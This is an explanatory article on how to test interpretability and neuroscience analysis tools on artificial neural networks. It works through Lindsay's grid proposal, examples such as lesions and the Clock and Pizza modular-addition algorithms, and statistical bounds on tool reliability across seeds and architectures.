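# Testing neural network analysis tools across architectures and training tasks

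## What counts as testing an analysis tool

An artificial neural network is a computer program built from many simple units that pass numbers to one another. To make it recognise faces or complete sentences, a learning procedure adjusts its internal numbers, often millions or billions of them, until its outputs are right. Nobody writes down the rules it follows, so a person can read all of those numbers and still not know how the network does its job. Analysis tools are procedures that take a network's activity, weights or responses and return a description meant to help explain how it works. Some come from neuroscience, where researchers use them to interpret brain recordings, and others come from computer science. Tools need testing because one that describes one network correctly can give a misleading account of another, but it is not obvious what such a test should consist of.

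### A small network and its parts

A program that reads handwritten digits is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Its input is a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, which makes 784 numbers. Behind the input sit 100 units, and behind those another ten, one for each digit from 0 to 9. Each unit multiplies every number that reaches it by a weight, the strength of that particular connection, then adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, for instance one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the unit's activation. For one of the 100 units in the middle:

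a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₈₄x₇₈₄ + b)

Here the x's are the pixel values, the w's are the weights, b is a constant offset and f is the nonlinear function. The program's answer is the digit whose output unit has the highest value.

Units at the same stage form a layer. A network's architecture is the kinds of units and layers it has and how they connect. The digit reader is a multilayer perceptron, in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer. A convolutional network slides small sets of shared weights across the image. A recurrent network has connections that loop back, so its activations depend on earlier inputs. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, works on a sequence of words or word fragments and computes at each position how much information to draw from the other positions.

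The weights start at random values, and this starting point is called the seed. During training, the network is shown labelled images, and each weight is adjusted slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The training task consists of the data and the objective, here a set of digit images and naming the digit in each. The training configuration includes the task, the training method and the method's settings, such as the size of each adjustment. Two networks with the same training configuration can still finish with different weights because their seeds differ.

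An intervention is a deliberate change to a network's activations, weights or inputs, made to test a causal claim. For example, if hidden unit 37 is active whenever the image shows a 7, that correlation doesn't show whether the network needs the unit to recognize 7s. Testing this requires setting the unit's activation to zero and counting the 7s the network then misclassifies. This kind of intervention is called an ablation, or a lesion in neuroscience.

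### Lindsay's proposal

In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay (2022) argues for testing analysis tools systematically. She observes that her field has a standard set of tools but little evidence about how well they work. A method can be mathematically sound and produce interesting results without leading anyone to a true and usable explanation. Interesting results are easy to get, because it is easy to find stories in complicated systems. A feeling of insight is not much help either, and Lindsay quotes the philosopher Carl Craver's remark that "the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding".

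The explanations Lindsay has in mind are simplified accounts of the steps by which a system turns inputs into outputs. They omit most of the detail, but they let a researcher reason about the system and predict the results of new experiments. In her test of a tool, a researcher therefore forms a hypothesis from the tool's output, derives a prediction from it, and runs a new experiment on the network. If the experiment confirms the prediction, the tool has produced what Lindsay calls experimentally validated understanding, or validated understanding for short. If the prediction fails, the tool has produced a possible but inaccurate explanation.

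Researchers often can't run the experiment that would show whether a tool's explanation of a brain is correct. In an artificial network, they can record every activation and change any weight, so they can't attribute an inadequate explanation to unrecorded regions. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) asked what experiments and analyses would yield understanding of a network about which everything is known, and a later study tried neuroscience tools on a microprocessor. Lindsay prefers neural networks to chips because neural networks share basic properties with brains. They don't have to work as brains do, as long as they meet the assumptions of the tool being tested. This requirement rules out some tools. For example, an analysis of correlated noise between neurons has little noise to measure in a network that gives the same response to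 the same image every time.

Lindsay lays the programme out as a grid, with tools as rows and networks as columns. The networks in her figure are a multilayer perceptron, a convolutional network and a recurrent network, all trained on handwritten digits, plus a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each row shows which networks a tool works on, and each column shows which tools work best on a network. The choice of networks also helps to separate the effects of architecture and training task, since the three digit networks differ in architecture and the two convolutional networks differ in training task. The verdicts in the cells, such as "Confirmed" and "Null", are only illustrations, because the paper proposes these tests and Lindsay did not run them.

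Most judgements of tools are coarser than this. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), for example, rates four families of tools on falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability, and finds that none currently meets all three. That is one verdict per family, whatever the network. Lindsay wants a verdict for every pairing, on a scale of four grades:

| Grade | What the analysis yields | Label in the grid |
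|---|---|---|
| Null | Nothing, or nothing anyone can interpret | Null |
| Interpretable | Some intuition, too vague to suggest an experiment | Inactionable |
| Actionable | A clear insight that guides the design of an experiment | Not confirmed, if the experiment fails |
| Confirmed | A clear insight that the experiment bears out | Confirmed |

"Not confirmed" has no grade of its own. A tool can get that label only by suggesting something definite enough to test, so the label counts as an actionable result, and a definite wrong lead ranks above a vague impression. This ordering makes sense for a researcher who always runs the follow-up experiment and learns from a failed prediction, but a definite wrong lead is the worst result in the table for someone who trusts the tool's output without testing it. Lindsay also wants researchers to choose the tools and networks in advance and report every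 outcome, so that failures stay on record.

### Noisy digits, step by step

Her worked example uses a digit classifier trained on images with different types of added noise, such as speckle or blur. The classifier is trained to name the digit, so the type of noise is irrelevant to the task. The tool is demixed principal component analysis, which Kobak, Brendel and colleagues developed for recordings from animals' brains (*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, 2016).

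It builds on ordinary principal component analysis. Show the network 10,000 noisy images, record the 100 hidden activations for each, subtract each unit's average, and write the results as a table X with 100 rows and 10,000 columns. Principal component analysis looks for a few weighted sums of the units from which one can rebuild the table with the least error. It finds the matrix D, with one row per component, that minimises

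‖X − DᵀDX‖²

This formula does not include the image labels, so a single component can easily mix information about the digit with information about the noise.

The demixed version brings the labels in. It splits the activity into parts:

X = X(digit) + X(noise type) + X(combination) + X(rest)

To get X(digit), replace each image's activity by the average over all images of the same digit. X(noise type) holds the corresponding averages for speckle, blur and so on. X(combination) holds whatever is peculiar to a pairing, such as 7s with speckle, and X(rest) holds the differences among images that share both labels. For each labelled part k, the method then finds one matrix, D(k), that compresses the full activity and another, F(k), that expands it again, so as to minimise

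‖X(k) − F(k)D(k)X‖²

Each row of D(k) gives one component, and the researcher checks how much of that component's variance is explained by the digit, the noise type or their combination.

If every component still mixes digit identity with noise type, the analysis is inconclusive. If the two separate cleanly, the analysis suggests that this layer holds them in separate subspaces, meaning separate sets of directions in the 100-dimensional space of activations. So far that is only an observation. To test it, the researcher rebuilds the layer's activity from all the components except the noise ones, feeds the result to the rest of the network and counts correct answers. Lindsay predicts that accuracy will go up, because the edit removes variation unrelated to the digit. If it does, the grade is "Confirmed".

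Rebuilding a layer's activity from a limited set of components loses some of it regardless of which components are removed, so activity rebuilt without the noise components is best compared with activity rebuilt from all the components. Kobak and colleagues point out that the axes their method finds for different labels need not be at right angles. Removing a noise axis can therefore also remove some digit information, and accuracy could fall even though the description of the layer was correct.

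### If accuracy stays where it was

Suppose the classifier scores 97 per cent both before and after the edit. Under a strict reading of the scheme, that result is "Not confirmed". But training rewarded the network for naming digits regardless of the noise, and it may have learned to do that.

The small digit reader computes its ten output scores by multiplying the 100 hidden activations h by a table of weights W, with ten rows and 100 columns, and adding constant offsets. If the noise adds a pattern n to the hidden activations, and Wn = 0, then W(h − n) = Wh, so removing the noise doesn't change the scores. Because W has only ten rows, the patterns that satisfy Wn = 0 form a space of at least 90 dimensions. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, extend the idea from one table of weights to everything downstream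 of a layer, and call the set of changes that leave the output unchanged the behavioural null-space.

The tool's description of the layer could be entirely right and the prediction drawn from it could still fail, because the prediction wrongly assumes that any noise information in the layer also affects the answer. Networks often carry information they do not use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that language networks encode properties their task does not require, even when the property is random noise. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found that a linear classifier could read many task variables from the activations of a network that solves Sudoku, mazes and grid puzzles. Ablating the directions that carried those variables had weak effects, or about as much effect as ablating random directions.

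A result that shows little change can also be taken as stronger support for a claim than it is. Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, kept only the principal components that held 95 per cent of the variance in three image classifiers, and accuracy changed by 0.03 percentage points on average. Yadav counts this as part of the evidence that the geometry of activations drives performance, but it fits at least as well with the simpler explanation that the classifiers made little use of the discarded directions.

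The intervention may also have failed. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measures two ways this can happen. An intervention lacks completeness if the targeted information remains in some form, and it lacks selectivity if it damages other information. In tests on the language model BERT, no method was reliable at every layer, and methods that remove a property were far less reliable than methods that replace its value with a different one. In the digit example, noise information might remain after the edit, or damage to the digit information might cancel out a small gain from removing the noise information.

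Further experiments can tell these cases apart. If a newly trained classifier can still predict the noise type from the edited activations, the removal was incomplete. Removing the same number of randomly chosen directions shows how much damage any edit of that size does; *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes this control from earlier work. The most direct check is to shift the activations far along the noise directions. If the answers still do not change, the original classifier discards the noise, and the researcher has confirmed a better explanation than the one that predicted a rise. Each grade in the grid therefore depends on how well the experimenter derives predictions, as well as on how good the tool is.

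### Whether the tester should know the answer

People who develop analysis tools usually test them on data where they already know what the tool should find. For a neural network, this means a mechanism that was deliberately built or trained into it. Lindsay thinks networks that nobody yet understands are a stronger test. Researchers who know the right answer may steer towards it without noticing and credit the tool. Hand-made test cases also tend to contain the tidy mechanisms people already expect, whereas trained networks may compute in ways no one has thought of. Uncovering one of those is stronger evidence for a tool than recovering a planted mechanism.

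Without a known answer, an explanation can be tested only by its predictions, and a wrong explanation can make a correct prediction. Thompson notes in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* that a person may fully understand an incorrect theory and be able to use it. Suppose one researcher thinks unit 37 detects 7s, and another thinks it detects any horizontal stroke along the top of the image. Both predict that switching the unit off will make the network worse at recognizing 7s, so that result would support both explanations.

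Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, show that many different explanations of one network can pass the same test perfectly. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every circuit, meaning every subset of units and connections that might carry out the behaviour. They found 85 circuits that reproduced XOR perfectly on their own, and on average about 536 consistent ways to read each circuit as a set of logic gates. They also took two different algorithms for XOR and searched for places in the network where each might be implemented. They tested each placement by changing internal values and checking whether the output changed as it should under that algorithm. Both algorithms had placements that passed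 perfectly, 159 in total. In a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These are toy networks, and the number of explanations fell when the researchers trained a network on several logic gates at once, so the figures may not carry over to large models. Méloux and colleagues also allow that an explanation may not need to be unique if it is useful for prediction and control. But a test that both algorithms pass can't be used to determine which one the network runs. Grant and colleagues also worry that an intervention can push activations into states the network never reaches by itself, where it may trigger dormant pathways that produce the predicted behaviour for the wrong reason.

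One remedy is to choose predictions that rival explanations get wrong. Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) takes up a call by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues for severe testing of claims about deep networks. Roughly, a claim passes a severe test only if it would probably have failed if it were false. *Position* (2026) proposes a similar standard, that an explanation should hold on new kinds of input where the supposed mechanism still applies but competing shortcuts fail. For unit 37, the experiment to run is on 5s, which also have a stroke along the top, because only one of the two researchers expects the network to get worse at them.

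The other remedy is to train models whose correct explanation is known in advance. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 language models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, each depending on one to four of ten input fields. They scored each tool by whether its output helped a separate AI system predict decisions it had not seen, much like the test of prediction Lindsay wants. Because they knew the rules, they could also check whether the explanation named the right fields. A hidden rule fixes which inputs determine the decision, but Zhong and colleagues say they do not claim the models store the rule internally as a decision tree. The simplest case with a known answer is an untrained control, a network with random weights, in which a tool for detecting learned computation should find none.

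An analysis tool needs testing both on networks whose mechanisms are known, to check whether it produces convincing but false results, and on networks whose mechanisms are unknown, to check whether it finds only what its designers had in mind. A tool that has passed only one kind of test may still fail the other.

### Whether there is an explanation to find

In 2023 Lindsay took up the subject again with David Bau, a computer scientist who studies the internal workings of AI models. In the abstract of *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding*, as quoted on Northeastern University's page for the paper, they ask what neuroscience tools would reveal about artificial networks, brains and, "most importantly", the tools themselves. The argument for testing is the same as before, but they now treat the artificial network as something to explain in its own right as well as practice for studying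 brains. This fits a larger idea that Lindsay presented at a New York University workshop in March 2023, that neuroscience, AI and neighbouring disciplines could merge into a single field of "neural systems understanding" (The Transmitter, *Can an emerging field called 'neural systems understanding' explain the brain?*). In such a field, tools invented by AI researchers belong in the grid alongside those from neuroscience.

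Mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out the algorithms inside trained networks, rests on the belief that these networks can be understood, according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026). Lillicrap and Kording doubt this in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019). They argue that a meaningful understanding has to be compact enough for a person to take in. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough never to lose. Nobody has found anything comparable for Go, and a network that plays Go well has to reflect the complexity of the game. Most of what an image classifier learns likewise comes from a world full of arbitrary facts. At the time, researchers had struggled to compress ImageNet classifiers below about 100,000 parameters, or to compress even networks that read handwritten digits into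 a form people could follow. Lillicrap and Kording advise studying the architecture, the objective and the learning rule instead, because these are compact.

Lindsay concedes that a given network may have no satisfying description. But she thinks it is reasonable to expect some account shorter than a full list of weights and activations, and says that if extensive testing found none, neuroscientists ought to know. Thompson objects that what people find intelligible changes as concepts and tools improve, so a network that no one understands today may be understood later.

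The grid helps somewhat with this disagreement. A single null result is ambiguous, because the tool may be poor or the network may have no compact explanation. If one tool finds nothing in any network while other tools succeed on them, the fault is probably in the tool. If many tools that work elsewhere all find nothing in one network, there is reason to suspect that the network has no compact explanation, though the tools might all be missing the same thing.

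## Why one tool succeeds on one network and fails on another

Every analysis tool relies on assumptions about the network. A lesion study, for example, relies on the assumption that removing a part the network needs will cause errors. A tool that works on one network can fail on another for four main reasons. The architecture may lack a property the tool relies on. The network may spread a computation over many units or contain several copies of it. The task may have more than one solution. And an intervention may push the network into a state that no real input produces.

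### Properties the architecture lacks

The simplest case is a tool that analyzes noise, which most artificial networks lack. A researcher could add noise, but Lindsay points out that the method of adding it would probably affect the result, and that the noise would play no real part in how the network works. Tools that analyze rhythms have a similar problem with feedforward networks, because signals pass only once from input to output. These tools are better suited to recurrent networks, where activity changes over time.

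Other mismatches are harder to notice because the tool still returns a number. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how closely two networks match in which inputs they represent as similar. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), the score can be low even for two networks that store the same features, if each network stores more features than it has units and the features have to share units.

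Lesion studies and tuning curves, which plot a unit's response against some property of the input, rely on the assumption that single units have their own roles. Lindsay cites several studies of artificial networks in which the tuning of single units mattered much less to performance than neuroscientists would expect. Two very small networks are enough to show how this can happen.

### Two networks that compute the same sum

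Let a and b be independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The task is to output a + b, which has variance 2. Both networks below do this perfectly, with two hidden units and no nonlinear function:

Network A: h₁ = a, h₂ = b, output = h₁ + h₂

Network B: h₁ = (a + b)/√2, h₂ = (a − b)/√2, output = √2 h₁

A researcher sets one hidden unit to zero and measures how much of the correct output's variance the damaged network still explains:

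share explained = 1 − (variance of the error) / (variance of the correct output)

Network A outputs b without its first unit. The error is a, which has variance 1, so the share of variance explained is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. Removing the second unit instead gives the same share. Network B outputs 0 without its first unit and explains none of the variance, but it still gives the right answer every time without its second unit.

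The lesions therefore suggest that both units of A contribute equally to the output and that only one unit of B contributes. Both descriptions are correct, but a researcher who had studied only A might conclude that adding two numbers takes two units, one for each input. B's second unit is also easy to misread. It has variance 1, like the first, and its correlation with a is 1/√2, or about 0.71, so a tuning curve would show it responding clearly to a even though it doesn't affect the output.

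Now keep B's hidden layer and train a new readout to report a and b separately. The solution is:

a = (h₁ + h₂)/√2, b = (h₁ − h₂)/√2

If the researcher removes the second unit, both outputs become (a + b)/2. The error in each has variance 1/2, so the network explains only half the variance in a and half the variance in b. The same lesion had no effect before, even though the unit's activity and tuning were exactly the same.

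| Network and task | Explained without first unit | Explained without second unit |
|---|---|---|
| A, output a + b | half | half |
| B, output a + b | none | all |
| A, output a and b separately | none of a, all of b | all of a, none of b |
| B, output a and b separately | half of each | half of each |

A tool that compares distances between activations would find no difference between the two hidden layers. B's activations are A's rotated by 45 degrees and reflected, so any two inputs are equally far apart in both networks. Lesions would also give matching results if the researcher removed directions instead of units. Removing the part of A's activity along the diagonal h₁ = h₂ destroys the whole output, just as removing B's first unit does.

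Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived every exact solution for two-layer linear networks. They found that a single function is compatible with almost any hidden code, and they even chose a solution whose hidden activations formed the shape of an elephant. Two networks can therefore compute the same function and still score as unrelated on a similarity measure. However, a network that has to tolerate small random changes to its weights does best if its hidden code drops whatever the task doesn't need. Tolerance to noisy inputs doesn't force this. In the example, the need to tolerate weight changes would remove a − b from both networks and leave only multiples of a + b. Braun and colleagues conclude that similar codes reliably indicate similar functions only when something constrains the codes in this way.

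### When single units are special

Nothing about a linear network favours A's units over B's. Mixing the hidden units with any invertible matrix Q leaves the output unchanged if the next layer applies Q⁻¹ to undo it.

This changes once a nonlinear function acts on each unit separately. The most common one, ReLU, turns negative values into zero. Suppose both networks apply it to their hidden units and receive the inputs (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Network A's hidden activity is (0, 0) in both cases. Network B's is (0, 0) for the first input and (0, 0.71) for the second. Since A's activity is the same for both inputs and B's differs, no later weights could turn A's activity into B's.

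In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) calculated which mixtures of a layer's units the next layer can undo for several nonlinear functions. ReLU allows only reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive number, and the S-shaped sigmoid function allows only reordering. Layers with these functions have a preferred set of units, which gives researchers some reason to study units one at a time.

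They tested the idea on ResNet-50, an image classifier, by counting the units whose responses matched a concept that people had labelled, such as a type of object. Rotating the activations, so that each new unit was a mixture of old ones, lowered the count. In a version without the ReLU at that point in the network, rotation made no difference. In ConvNeXt, another classifier with no nonlinearity there, rotation raised the count. Both networks without the nonlinearity had far fewer matching units even before rotation, so a tool that looks for concepts in single units would have found less in them.

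The preferred set of units can differ between networks. Godfrey and colleagues also joined the early layers of one convolutional network to the later layers of another that differed only in its seed. When they only reordered and rescaled units at the join, accuracy stayed within 10 percentage points of the originals at all but one layer. When they allowed any linear mixture of units, accuracy was higher and nearly matched the originals. The order and scale of units therefore explain much, but not all, of the difference between seeds.

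Transformer layers pass information to one another by adding their outputs to a shared channel, the residual stream. No ReLU acts on the channel itself. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) found that networks with different seeds used this channel in coordinate systems that looked randomly rotated relative to one another. McCann tested this with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites activations as combinations of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. An autoencoder fitted to one copy of the small language model Pythia-70m reconstructed another copy's activations less accurately than always guessing their average. After a single rotation, it worked almost as well as on the original network. McCann also reports that the dictionaries from different seeds matched closely before any rotation. Directions in randomly rotated coordinates should look unrelated, so the rotation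 may not be the full explanation.

### Spare copies

If the first unit of network B is duplicated and the weight from each copy to the output is halved, the network computes the same sum as before. Removing one copy now leaves three quarters of the variance explained, whereas removing the original unit left none. With n copies sharing the weight equally, removing one leaves 1 − 1/n² of the variance explained. For ten copies that is 99 per cent, so a researcher who lesioned units one at a time would conclude that none of them matters much. Removing all ten together would leave none of the variance explained, but the researcher would first have to know which ten units are copies.

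### States the network never reaches

Suppose a unit's activation h always lies between 4 and 6 on real inputs, and a unit in the next layer computes max(3 − h, 0), which is therefore always 0. If a researcher lesions the first unit by setting h to 0, the second unit's output jumps to 3 and may change the answer. The researcher may then wrongly attribute that effect to something the first unit does on real inputs. In a network without the second unit, the same lesion might have no effect. Setting h to its average of 5 avoids the problem here, but an average can also be a value that never occurs, for instance if h is always either 0 or 10. Researchers who test circuits must also choose what to put in place of the signals they remove.

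Tools that estimate an intervention's effect without running it can also be inaccurate when the change is large. Attribution patching multiplies the planned change in an activation by the gradient, which measures how steeply the output or the error responds to small changes. The estimate is accurate if the response is close to linear across the whole change. McCann compared these estimates with measured effects for the six layers of a trained Pythia-70m and found a correlation of only 0.05. In five tiny transformers trained on sequences of brackets, the correlations ranged from −0.63 to 0.59. His explanation is that training flattens the error surface around a network's normal activations, so the slope there is small and noisy and is a poor predictor of the effect of larger changes. The estimates should be much better before training.

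Integrated gradients, which adds up the gradient along the whole path from one activation to the other, raised the correlation on Pythia-70m to 0.98. McCann acknowledges that this agreement is close to a mathematical identity. The estimate now matches the ablation, but the ablated network may still be in a state it would never reach by itself.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Even if a tool's assumptions hold, an explanation that is correct for one network can be wrong for another that solves the task differently. The best-studied example is modular addition, in which sums wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers from 0 to 58, wrapping around at 59.

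Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found that such networks arrange the numbers in a circle. The number a gets the coordinates (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/59 for some whole number k. The network then adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

The Clock algorithm gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum. This requires multiplication, which the network can do with attention, the mechanism that sets how much information to draw from each position.

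Zhong and colleagues compared a standard transformer with one whose attention they had fixed, so that it always drew equally on both inputs. The fixed-attention network arranged the numbers in a circle as well, and anyone who looked only at that circle would have expected the Clock. But this network had no easy way to multiply. Zhong and colleagues concluded that it averages the two points instead, which gives a point inside the circle:

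cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum fall on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which slice of the circle the point lies in, as if it were a topping on a pizza. Absolute values are enough for this, and ReLU units compute those easily. The Pizza algorithm's score is:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes the score weak when the inputs are nearly opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre of the face, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10.

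Under the Pizza formula, a small change to either input's coordinates affects the score in the same way, which is generally not true under the Clock formula. The similarity between the score's gradients for the two inputs was 99 per cent in the fixed-attention network and 33 per cent in the standard one. Under the Pizza formula, the score should also depend on the difference a − b, and this dependence was far stronger in the fixed-attention network.

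Zhong and colleagues then cut the number coordinates down to a single circle. In the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the scores. The Clock formula still explained about 75 per cent, which could easily have passed for success if nobody had thought of the Pizza formula. The experiment also revealed a real case of duplication. The network got 32.8 per cent of sums right with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three, because each circle fails on different pairs and the others make up for it.

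The researchers mixed fixed and standard attention in different proportions and found that networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as attention grew stronger. Wider networks switched at a higher attention strength. A setting with no visible effect on accuracy can therefore determine which explanation is right. However, only about a third of the one-layer networks and 6 per cent of the four-layer networks passed a strict test for circular coordinates. Many of the rest used other arrangements, which the paper leaves largely unexplained.

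### Are they really two algorithms?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one method. The method resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several other numbers. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it has to be 10. Each unit in the networks responds to a limited set of candidate answers, and units with different values of k respond to different sets. The correct answer is the one that is in all the sets. The theory predicts that the number of different k values grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and they found this in both types of transformer and in multilayer perceptrons.

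In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that the Clock occurs in practice. They grouped units that share a value of k and studied each group as a whole, in hundreds of new networks and in two that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both types of transformer, the activity entering the first layer after attention formed a flat disc, the shape produced by adding two points on a circle, as in the Pizza. Neither of the 2023 measures always distinguished the two types.

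In their appendix, however, they report a very strong statistical difference between the two types in gradient similarity. In the single-circle experiment, the fixed-attention network's accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, while the standard network's accuracy didn't depend on a − b. A shared disc in one layer explains neither the gradient difference nor the accuracy difference. The two types may well count as the same for understanding how these networks represent numbers, but the difference still matters for predicting which sums a network will get wrong after an intervention.

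Architecture matters even on the unifying account. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues fed the two numbers into a perceptron side by side instead of adding their coordinates first, the disc became a torus, a doughnut-like surface that here takes four dimensions to describe. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) shows that the random starting weights, which depend on the seed, determine which values of k a network ends up with, so a list of the important values in one network may not hold for another.

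The Fourier transform, which researchers use to find the circles, can fail when the task changes from addition to multiplication. It splits a pattern into regular waves. In networks that add, it picks out a few clear frequencies, but in networks that multiply, earlier work found all frequencies present and no clear structure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) uses a version of the transform suited to multiplication, which lists the numbers as powers of one number. With modulus 7, the powers of 3, starting from 3⁰, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. Since 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying the numbers then amounts to adding their exponents, so the apparent lack of structure may have come from listing the numbers in the wrong order.

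Language models add to the variety of mechanisms. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B computes sums that wrap around, with periods such as 7, 12 or 24, by adding the numbers in ordinary base 10 and then converting the total, whereas the small networks do everything in one step. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that language models of about a billion parameters from different families produced the same abilities through different mechanisms. A single model can also use several mechanisms for what researchers call one task. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit found on one variant of a task, for example with sentences in the active voice, was faithful to another variant in fewer than half of the pairs tested.

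### Deciding when two networks share an interpretation

If the same interpretation fits two networks, researchers could study the smaller one and apply the result to the larger. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that this may fail if networks converge only on broad computational patterns and encode them differently, because detailed findings might then hold for only one family of models or one task.

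Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to check for a shared interpretation without first working out what it is. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't contribute to the behaviour, which should leave the interpretation intact. Then they compare hidden activations. If two networks work differently, each should resemble its own variants more than it resembles the other network. If they work the same way, its own variants should be closer only about half the time. The method runs this comparison n times in each direction, counts the s cases in which the variant was closer, and computes:

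congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

The score is 0 when the variant always wins (s = 2n) and 1 when it wins half the time (s = n).

They first tested this on known mechanisms. They wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, built each into a transformer, and generated 100 variants of each. Four programs sorted the list and two counted its entries. Pairs of networks with the same program scored high. Pairs with different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting program averaged 0.01, so the score also reflected partial similarity.

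The real language models had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier studies had found one circuit for this task in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two of the Pythia models scored unexpectedly high against particular GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva can only speculate about the reason. This test is weaker than the one with built-in programs because both the variants and the expected answer come from the earlier circuit studies. If those studies misidentified the parts that matter, the variants may not share an interpretation.

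*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) searches each network for a small set of directions in activation space that is both necessary and sufficient for a task, then checks whether separately trained networks share that set. It reports that six language models share a single direction for making verbs agree with their subjects, and that changing the activity along this direction steers which verb form they produce. Because the method looks for directions, it would also find that a + b matters in both network A and network B, whichever units carry it.

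## What a set of tested networks can show about a tool

A researcher choosing a tool for a new network needs a rule of the form "this tool is reliable on networks with property P", where P might be an absence of loops or a particular kind of unit. The evidence for such a rule is a table of outcomes, like one row of Lindsay's grid. The examples below count her highest grade, "Confirmed", as a success and everything else as a failure.

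### Sixty networks and a misleading average

Suppose a researcher trains three architectures on two tasks, naming handwritten digits and naming items of clothing, with ten seeds for each combination. That makes 3 × 2 × 10 = 60 networks. The tool succeeds as follows:

| Architecture | Digits | Clothing | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| Convolutional network | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 100% |
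| Recurrent network | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0% |

The pooled success rate is 40 out of 60, or 67 per cent, but none of the three architectures has that rate. Someone relying on it to analyse recurrent networks of this kind would expect the tool to work two times out of three, but it would fail every time. The pooled rate also depends on how many networks of each kind the researcher trained. With twice as many recurrent networks, it would be 50 per cent, even though the tool is the same.

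Training every architecture on every task shows whether a tool's failures depend on the architecture, the task or both. If a researcher trained the recurrent networks only on clothing and the others only on digits, either the architecture or the task could explain the failures. Testing every combination also shows whether the effect of one depends on the other, for example if the tool fails on recurrent networks only when they classify clothing. In the illustrative grid in Lindsay's paper, only the convolutional network appears with two tasks, so the grid couldn't show whether changing the task matters as much for the other architectures.

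Networks can also differ in how strongly they show the behaviour the tool is meant to explain. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) compared tools on language models they had trained in several ways to have the same odd habits. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often, because a stronger habit might be easier to find. The tools' success still varied greatly with the training method, the habit and the architecture.

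### More seeds or more architectures

Seeds are repeats within a condition. If a tool fails on a share π of all the networks that a given configuration can produce, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent seeds is (1 − π)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives this formula for small medical trials in which no patient has a bad reaction. For 30 seeds without a failure, the bound is about 9.5 per cent. For ten seeds it is 26 per cent, so each perfect score in the table above is compatible with a failure rate of one in four.

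The bound for 30 seeds applies only to new seeds of the same architecture and training configuration. If the tool has worked on all three architectures tested, the upper bound on the share of architectures on which it fails is about 63 per cent. Even this bound holds only if the three are a random sample of all the architectures of interest. Training a thousand seeds of each would lower the bound for each configuration to 0.3 per cent but would not change the 63 per cent bound. Getting the bound across architectures below 10 per cent would take 29 architectures without a failure.

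The two bounds are easy to confuse when 30 networks consist of ten seeds from each of three architectures. Applying the 9.5 per cent bound to architectures in general would treat the networks as 30 independent cases, but there are only three if success depends entirely on the architecture.

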